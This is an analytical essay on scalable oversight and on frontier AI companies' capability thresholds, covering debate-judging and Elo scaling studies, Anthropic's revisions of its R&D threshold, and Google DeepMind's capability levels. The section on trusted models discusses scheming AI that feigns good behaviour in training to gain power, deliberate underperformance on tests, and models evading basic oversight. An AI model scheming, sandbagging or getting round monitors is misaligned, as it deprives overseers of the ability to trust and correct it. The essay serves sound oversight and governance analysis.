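In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind varied the capability gap between a judge and the models it judged, using nine sets of questions and about 5 million calls to language models. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers, and the judge decided which was right. The team compared the judge's accuracy with its accuracy when it answered alone.

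For questions where judge and debaters had the same information, the results were as follows.

| Judge | Effect of hearing the debate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the debate had no effect. With several comparisons, 0.037 is modest evidence, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the benefit was small or absent. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. If so, the claim that "a weak judge can supervise a strong model" needs a lower limit on the judge's capability, which the word "weak" doesn't specify.

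The study also tested judges that were weak because they lacked information. In some tasks the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. Debate helped every judge on these tasks except Gemma 7B, including one that was the same model as the debaters and was weaker only because it lacked the article. A judge with access to the article did better still, which suggests that ignorance is easier to fix than inability. Results from one kind of gap may therefore be a poor guide to the other, and people who supervise superhuman AI would probably face both.

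### Measuring the gap in Elo points

Chess has a standard way to express such gaps as a number. In the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied it to contests between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat the oversight. If the overseer has rating G and the other model has rating H, then:

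chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. It falls to 36% if the overseer is 100 points behind, to 24% at 200 points, and to 9% at 400 points.

The team rated each model separately in its two roles and related these ratings to its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The effect of a given gap in general rating differed between contests. In debate, models with higher general ratings were better judges but about equally good debaters. In a contest about finding hidden flaws in code, general ability helped the opposing model more than the overseer.

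Engels and colleagues estimate that, for a general gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three contests. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time. These estimates assume that developers bridge the gap in the best number of steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

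This is far more informative than "weak" and "strong", but the numbers are based on 14 models whose general ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. The figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, assuming they stay straight.

Elo ratings do not measure absolute capability either. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A gap of 400, like a ratio of 0.5, could separate two poor models or two superhuman ones. A reader can learn about absolute capability from the ratings only by knowing what some of the rated models can do.

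Readers also can't compare Elo gaps across papers without checking the details. Engels and colleagues divide the rating gap by 400 in the Elo formula, while Kenton and colleagues, who rated debaters, divide it by 500. A 400-point gap therefore gives the weaker side a 9% chance of winning on the first scale and 14% on the second. Kenton and colleagues' ratings also reflect success at persuading a particular judge, while Engels and colleagues' reflect which replies people like.

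### What "trusted" adds

Engels and colleagues also label the models in their chain of oversight "trusted" and "untrusted". Trusted models oversee stronger, untrusted ones, which become the trusted models of the next step. Trust depends on what people know about a model as well as on the model itself, so "trusted" and "untrusted" are not synonyms for "weak" and "strong", though the two pairs often appear together.

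In alignment research, a trusted model is usually one that developers are confident is not scheming. Kenton and colleagues describe a scheming AI as one that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Developers are usually confident because the model seems too weak to do this. Calling a model "trusted" therefore involves judging both that it is incapable of scheming and that the evidence for this is good enough to rely on.

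"Trusted" and "untrusted" differ here from their everyday meanings. A trusted model may make mistakes constantly, as long as they are not deliberate. An untrusted model may be perfectly well-behaved, but nobody has established this to the required standard. Testers may have found something worrying, got inconclusive results, or not looked. A small model from an unknown developer could be both weak and untrusted.

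"Too weak to scheme" is also an imprecise label. A scheming model would presumably need to understand its own situation, plan over long periods and behave consistently while it waited. Some companies now have thresholds for stealth and sabotage that cover related abilities. Since capabilities are uneven, a model with a low general rating may still have these abilities. The judgement also depends on the model's tools, because a model that cannot carry out a long plan from memory might manage it if it can keep notes.

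A model can lose the label without changing. Suppose it succeeds at some worrying task 2% of the time. If testers give it 20 attempts, it has a 67% chance of failing them all, in which case they may reasonably conclude that it lacks the ability. If another team gives it 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.2%, so the second team will almost certainly take away a label that the first team granted. Better elicitation can have the same effect, and so can discovering that a test was easier or harder than its designers thought.

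More attempts do not help if the model is deliberately doing badly. A failed test is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying, and a model capable of scheming might have a reason not to. Testers therefore need an independent reason to think they are seeing its best effort. This is hardly a problem for very limited models, because their weakness is obvious from everything they do, but it is a problem for models near the boundary, where the label is most disputed.

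Developers who want more from their models also cannot keep trusting them for long on the grounds that they are weak. An AI that is "transformatively useful" for safety research would need to plan, understand its situation and work for long periods without help, and those abilities make it hard to maintain that the AI is "too weak to scheme". A developer could still trust such a model, but would need evidence about its goals instead of its limits.

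The same shift happens inside the chain that Engels and colleagues describe. The first overseer might deserve trust because it is weak. Each later overseer is stronger, and counts as trusted because the previous step of oversight succeeded. If each step has a 90% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that three in a row succeed is 73%. The last model would still be labeled "trusted", like the first, but there would be considerably less reason to trust it.

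## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and its AI R&D threshold

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy let the company keep its ordinary safeguards on a model only if it could show that the model fell well short of certain dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, the company had to act as though the model had them. This rule appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one of nine versions of the policy that the company issued between September 2023 and July 2026. Over those versions, Anthropic twice narrowed the meaning of its best-known label, "ASL" (AI Safety Level), and five times rewrote its threshold for dangerously autonomous AI. That threshold became one for AI that speeds up AI research.

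### What "ASL" refers to

"ASL" stands for AI Safety Level. The first version of the policy used the term for both models and safeguards, so "ASL-3" could mean a model with certain dangerous abilities or the protections such a model needed. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and introduced "capability thresholds" to determine when each set of safeguards was necessary. It wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of sorting whole models into categories, which makes sense for models that are more capable in some areas than in others.

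After that change, "this model is under ASL-3" described how Anthropic protected the model and did not establish what the model could do. Under the rule for doubtful cases, the company might apply ASL-3 to a model that lacked the dangerous capability.

The numbers in the threshold names could also mislead, because they did not always match the safeguard levels. In the 2025 policy, CBRN-3, a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, required ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4. But AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, along with a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security.

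Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The earlier text had explicitly exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That may well be right, but "ASL-3 security" covered fewer threats in June 2025 than it had in April.

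In a post about the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It had once promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models of the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

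The observation is correct for models whose capabilities develop unevenly. A model may become dangerous in biology long before it can do a researcher's job, so there may never be a single moment when the whole model moves from level 3 to level 4. But Anthropic could have set a separate deadline for each threshold. Without those deadlines, ASL-4 was still largely undefined in February 2026, when the company stopped using ASLs for future models.

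Since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), "ASL" has referred only to the safeguards the company maintains for existing models. Anthropic had found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", so for more capable models the policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. The company also doubted that it could meet the higher requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its own top security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

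### The "zone of ambiguity"

Another reason for the rewrite was that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Anthropic had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which settled how to protect its own models. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and its case to them was weak because nobody could be certain that the condition in the if-then commitment had been met.

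Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and supported a large laboratory trial in the hope of resolving it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked, including the AI answers in search engines.

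The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories routinely use.

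| | With AI models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. It did better on several other measures, and its members got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

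Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it turned out to be too small to show whether the models helped. Its result is only weak evidence that the models gave no help, though it is somewhat better evidence against a very large benefit.

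A determined attacker might also have got more out of the same models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

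A much larger trial would have narrowed the range but not settled whether a model had crossed the threshold. Even if the company had known that the true figure was exactly 1.4, it would still have had to decide whether that was enough to "significantly help" a novice.

The AI assistance being tested also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. By 18 February 2026, the date on the paper, Anthropic had already published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that such studies take so long that more powerful models appear before they finish.

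### Five rewrites of one threshold

The threshold for AI research changed much more than the weapons threshold, which kept the phrase "significantly help" from 2025 on. The AI research threshold developed from an earlier one for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning roughly that an AI could keep itself running without people, for instance by earning money and spending it on copies of itself.

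| Version | What AI has to be able to do | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Replicate and adapt autonomously | None |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "Significantly advance" AI development | Little in the summary of changes |
| 2.1, March 2025 (AI R&D-4) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | A junior researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.1, March 2025 (AI R&D-5) | Cause "dramatic acceleration" | Average yearly progress from 2018 to 2024 |
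| 3.0, February 2026 | Compress two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replace all research staff at up to 5 times the cost, or double the rate of progress | Anthropic's staff, or the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, with a stricter test for doubling | Also the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

Anthropic later described the 2023 threshold as an attempt to set *some* threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not require ASL-3, and it made them a checkpoint that triggered more testing. In the 2025 versions, a model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and a model below the checkpoint counted as below both AI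 R&D thresholds. This was the most testable wording in the series, but Anthropic could use it only to clear weak models. Once models could do such tasks, Anthropic had to judge them against the thresholds themselves.

AI R&D-4, which first appears as a separate threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), had a definite reference group, because Anthropic employs junior researchers and knows what they do. However, "fully automate" means that a model's weakest relevant skill determines whether it meets the threshold, as in the definition of PASTA. The threshold could also become harder to meet without any change to its text. If junior researchers hand their routine tasks to AI, their job will consist of the tasks that AI does worst.

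In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both AI R&D thresholds with a single one, close to the old AI R&D-5. Its "working operationalization" of the new threshold was that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic said it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. A new threshold for sabotage covers some of the same worries about misaligned models.

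Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of progress and set out two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This resembles Greenblatt's definition of AI that dominates top human experts, including the factor of five. Here too, a single missing skill can prevent a model from qualifying.

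The other way to reach the threshold is to produce a particular effect, with any mixture of skills. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The baseline used to be a fixed period in the past, but it became the progress researchers would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

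The July version adds a second comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. Suppose that progress runs at 10 units a year and would have slowed to 5 without AI. AI has doubled the rate, which satisfies the comparison in the April text. If the fastest rate without significant AI contributions was also 10, progress would have to reach 20 units a year to satisfy the second comparison.

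Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI ever faster, and that a steady rate gives little reason to expect one. The April text required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, while the July text requires that this "seems likely". Anthropic's purpose is reasonable, but both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic conceded in the same document that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

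### Why double the progress turns 9 into 81

The policy's own example starts from a year in which computing power for training grows 3 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together they give a ninefold increase in effective computing power, the amount of ordinary computing power that would have produced the same improvement:

one year at the normal rate = 3 × 3 = 9

two years' progress in one year = 9 × 9 = 81

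The answer is 81 rather than 18 because each year's growth multiplies the previous year's result. Reaching only 18 in a year would mean progress was about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

Doubling researchers' productivity is much less demanding. Suppose it doubles progress in algorithms while computing power grows as before. In a year, algorithms improve 3 × 3 = 9 times and computing power grows 3 times, for a total of 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81 through algorithms alone, researchers would have to improve them 27 times in a year, which is three years' worth of normal progress in algorithms. In practice, a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably keep the total below 27. This helps to explain why the 12-fold productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported came with only about a doubling of progress.

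The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, that better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2.8, and that refinements after the main training had added another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year. Two years at that rate gives 35², or 1,225, which the policy rounds to about 1,000. Against that baseline, a year of 81-fold growth would be only about 1.2 times the normal rate.

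The last factor of 3 was an informal estimate. Without it, the yearly baseline falls from 35 to about 12, and the target from over 1,200 to about 140. The 9 in the 2026 versions is only an illustration, so a reader can't check a claimed doubling without first finding out what rate Anthropic considers normal.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's first close decisions were about the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold. As it had for Opus 4.5, it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

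Under the policy, crossing AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security and a written argument about the risks from misaligned models. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 along with its decision. This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful label, because the company did much of what the threshold required without having to settle whether the model had crossed it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4.

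The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. METR reviewed two parts of the report.

METR published the first review, on misalignment, on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's heading for the review, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. An argument that relies on limited abilities has to be made again for each stronger model, so it matters a good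 deal whether the company can tell when those limits no longer hold.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), suggests that Anthropic may not promptly notice when a model crosses the AI R&D threshold. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which a model should set off before the danger is high.

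METR published its estimate of Anthropic's overall acceleration on the same day. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' report, thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed", as Mowshowitz records in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The case is strong but not conclusive, because the wording of the threshold leaves several choices open:

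- The estimated growth in Anthropic's scores, 1.9 times the earlier rate, could lie on either side of double.
- With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. The policy refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose.
- AI's share of the acceleration, by METR's guess, amounts to a factor of about 1.7, which falls short of double.
- METR's earlier period already included some help from AI. Against a period with no such help, the speed-up might be larger.

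Outsiders could not have made even this rough comparison from released models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no other change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, and Anthropic decides who sees their scores.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the AI R&D threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card is dated 9 November. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold. An earlier amendment had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect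 from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on observations of current models.

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows a decision based on expected progress, and the 2025 wording of AI R&D-5 also allowed a projection. But the label's use has moved far from describing what a model can do. It began with a standard for a model, the entry-level researcher, while the November decision is about the company's pace and may hold before any single model qualifies.

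This makes the consequences of the decision less clear. Under the April text, a *model* is "highly capable" if it crosses the AI R&D threshold. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits important information from its public version. If no current model has crossed the threshold, it is unclear whether that duty has begun. Another commitment also applies when the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, so expecting to develop one is enough to trigger it. Anthropic must then delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

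The decision also shows how different the two ways of meeting the threshold are. According to co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary, quoted by ETV Bharat, METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Models that could replace the entire research staff could make those contributions. "Anthropic has met its AI R&D threshold" therefore means that research is speeding up, not that AI can replace the researchers.

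### Whether a threshold should change

Anthropic defends its revisions by arguing that detailed rules become outdated. Its early experience supports this, since keeping two of its original rules would not have made it any safer. The first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this forced teams to rush their tests instead of improving their methods, and it finished one round three days late because it was working on better elicitation. It also dropped a fixed safety margin of six times the computing power between a tested model and a threshold, because nobody could predict capabilities precisely enough to justify the number.

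Some revisions also made a threshold clearer. Until May 2026, the policy's higher biology threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now applies to AI that could stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the AI models of 2023. The threshold now also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19.

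Critics reply that a commitment is supposed to hold when keeping it becomes inconvenient, and that a company has not committed itself to much if it can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, objected that version 3 abandons the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

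The timing of the changes makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule it out, and tightened the test for doubling four months before declaring that it had met the threshold. The company had a sound reason for each change, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether it would have found that reason as persuasive if its models had been further from the threshold. Judging each model against both the old and new wording for a year or so after a change would show the effect of the revision with little extra work.

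Anthropic did declare the threshold met, which counts against the simplest version of the criticism. It did so on the basis of a forecast, while judging that its newest released model still fell short, and the stricter wording did not prevent this. The old policy was also less firm than it may now look. The 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and it let the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy decide how to interpret ambiguous passages.

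The threshold's requirements changed more. Under the 2025 text, an observed or projected doubling of progress would have required Anthropic, at a minimum, to protect against theft by states. Under the 2026 text, Anthropic is to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and publish its findings for outside review. Anthropic now recommends protection against the strongest states for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following that recommendation on its own.

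## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for dangerous capabilities "critical capability levels", or CCLs. A CCL describes the model, and the safeguards have separate names, which avoids the confusion that surrounded "ASL-3". The current definitions, in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026), cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research.

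### From a path to harm to a definition

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and defines the critical capability level (CCL) as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. The standard was slightly looser when Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of the framework, because a model needed only enough capability to "play a role" in causing the harm.

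In a hypothetical attack on a power company, the attackers have to find a flaw in its software, write a program that exploits it, move through the network unnoticed and operate the switching equipment. If a criminal group can already do everything except the last step, a model that understands the equipment would make the attack possible. Another group might know the equipment well but be unable to write the program. There are then two minimal sets of capabilities, and a model with either would be dangerous. The method suits models with uneven abilities because it is based on particular missing skills rather than general intelligence.

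The published definitions leave out most of this analysis. They describe the harm that would follow, but not the skills that would cause it. A full list of what attackers lack might help attackers, so there is a case for keeping it private, but outsiders then cannot check a model against it.

### Warnings below the level

Two other kinds of threshold sit below the CCLs.

| | What reaching it indicates | What the company does |
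|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A CCL may be reached before the next full assessment | Studies how close the model is and prepares a response |
| Tracked capability level (TCL) | Without safeguards, the model may pose a risk of "significant" harm | Adds safeguards in proportion and assesses the remaining risk |
| Critical capability level (CCL) | Without safeguards, the model may pose a risk of "severe" harm | Does the same, writes a safety case (an argument that the risk is acceptable) and considers a recommended level of security |

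An alert threshold is an indicative threshold, meaning a result that the company treats as a sign but not as proof. It can be based on test scores, expert opinion or other evidence. Suppose models gain 10 points on a test between assessments, and the company thinks the CCL corresponds to a score of 80. The company should then set the alert at 70 or lower, or at 60 or lower if the gain doubles to 20 points. Choosing the score that corresponds to the CCL is the hard part, because the definition of a CCL doesn't include one.

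The framework lets the company move the alert threshold in either direction. If a model triggers the alert but seems far from the CCL, the response may include updating the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) had suggested additional assessments in the same situation. Changing a threshold that triggers too early is sensible, but outsiders need to see the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change to tell whether the company changed it only to keep a model from triggering the alert.

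Google DeepMind added TCLs in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner. One of the two so far covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. The framework doesn't define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or amount of damage, so the boundary between this TCL and the CCL above it is a matter of judgement.

The other is the "stealth and situational awareness" TCL. A model reaches it if it can discover and use relevant details of its own setting, and get around basic oversight, well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Models are usually called trusted because they are considered "too weak to scheme", and this level is close to the point where that stops being true. Because the definition depends partly on what evaluators can rule out, better evidence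 could take a model out of the category without any change in the model.

Version 3.0 included the same standard, called "instrumental reasoning level 1", but only as an illustration. It also had a second level, for models that might undermine control even while people monitored their outputs, including their written reasoning. Version 3.1 put the first level into effect and has no separate equivalent of the second.

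### Uplift and severe scale

A model reaches the CCL for weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift "in reference scenarios", and this uplift results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber CCL requires "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to result in additional expected harm at the same scale. Both CCLs compare the model with a baseline without generative AI, so earlier chatbots do not become part of the baseline.

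Most of the other terms need interpretation. The framework does not describe the reference scenarios, although a model might help greatly in one and not at all in another. In the cyber definition, "sufficient" means sufficient to produce severe expected harm, so testers cannot measure sufficiency separately from that harm.

"Additional expected harm at severe scale" also has two readings. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is 10 deaths a year. The model qualifies if the phrase means any increase in the expected harm from severe events, but it may not if the additional expected harm must itself be severe.

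The word "uplift" suggests an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI companies, listed only one such trial, which Anthropic ran, and none by Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Such a trial measures the quality of a plan. Estimating expected harm also requires estimates of how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do.

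Whether a model reaches a cyberattack threshold can also depend on what defenders do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, calls clear thresholds "inherently difficult" because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while people fix old ones. A model that finds a certain kind of flaw may greatly help attackers at first but hardly help them once everyone has installed the fix.

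The CCL for harmful manipulation, which the company labels exploratory, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. The definition also requires that the change would cause harm at severe scale. An experiment can measure a change in belief, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, but it cannot show directly that the change would cause such harm.

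### An acceleration that has already happened

The framework has two CCLs for machine-learning research and development (ML R&D). A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and this has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates.

This definition describes something that has happened rather than something the model can do. Suppose two companies own identical models. One uses its model throughout its research, which speeds up considerably, while the other uses its model only to answer customers' questions. Only the first company's model has reached the level. Yet the framework calls for protecting such a model because a thief with unrestricted access could use it to develop even more powerful AI, and the second company's model would be just as useful to a thief.

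It may also be hard to tell which model caused the event. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' working methods, not from one model. If three models each contribute a third of a large speed-up, it is unclear whether any of them has reached the level. "Historical rates" is ambiguous without a start and end year, and the choice of years mattered a great deal for Anthropic's threshold. "AI progress" could mean progress at Google or in the whole field.

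One advantage of recording an event is that the company can look at its own research instead of guessing from benchmarks. With weapons or cyberattacks, testers have to allow for attackers who put more effort into elicitation than the testers did. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does, so it treats its own progress as a fair guide to what its models can do. That seems reasonable, though a rival that organised its research better around AI might get more out of the same model.

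The disadvantage is that the framework's recommendation of stronger security takes effect only when a model reaches the level, which happens after research has sped up. Any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold.

To reach "ML R&D automation level 1", a model must be able to take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. This is much easier to picture than "substantially accelerating" because it names an employer, a kind of team and a cost. In principle, Google could give a model one team's projects for a few months and compare the results and costs.

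"Any team" can mean at least one team or every team. On the first reading, a model might reach the level if it could replace one small group whose work is easy to score, such as a group that tunes training methods against benchmarks. On the second, it must be able to do even the hardest job in the hardest team. The framework suggests the second reading, since it warns that models at this level could lead to capabilities far beyond the other CCLs in a short time. The price condition also means a model can reach the level without improving, if the cost of running it falls far enough.

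### Four versions of two levels

Google DeepMind has rewritten its cyber level and its acceleration level since 2024. The table starts with the company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, hosts the second version as *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

| Version | Help with cyberattacks | Acceleration of AI research |
|---|---|---|
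| 1.0, May 2024 | Could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory if widely used, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Could significantly assist high-impact attacks, reducing their overall cost at least tenfold | Could be used, or had been used, to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
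| 3.0, September 2025 | Gives "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm at severe scale | Has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same | The same |

Google DeepMind removed the numbers from both levels, dropping the tripling in version 2.0 and the tenfold saving in version 3.0. Version 3.0 also removed the possibility of a model reaching the acceleration level because of what it *could* be used for.

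Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The newer definition for cyberattacks is sharper in the sense that it refers directly to harm. Under the 2025 definition, a model that cut the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000 would have met the required cost reduction even if it led to no additional attacks. But the newer definition is much harder to test, because expected harm depends on attackers and defenders whom nobody can observe in advance, while a researcher can estimate the cost of an attack with and without a model.

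The safeguards changed separately. According to Google DeepMind (2025), version 2.0 introduced recommended security levels for the CCLs. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for all the misuse levels from Security Level 2 on RAND's scale to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends Level 3 for acceleration and Level 4 for automation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, described the change to 2+ as a commitment, but the framework lets the company instead judge its existing security adequate or decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights publicly outweigh the risks.

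### What other companies release

One reason Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate is that it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It reasons similarly about safeguards against misuse, holding that its own release probably adds little risk if models of similar capability are already public with few protections.

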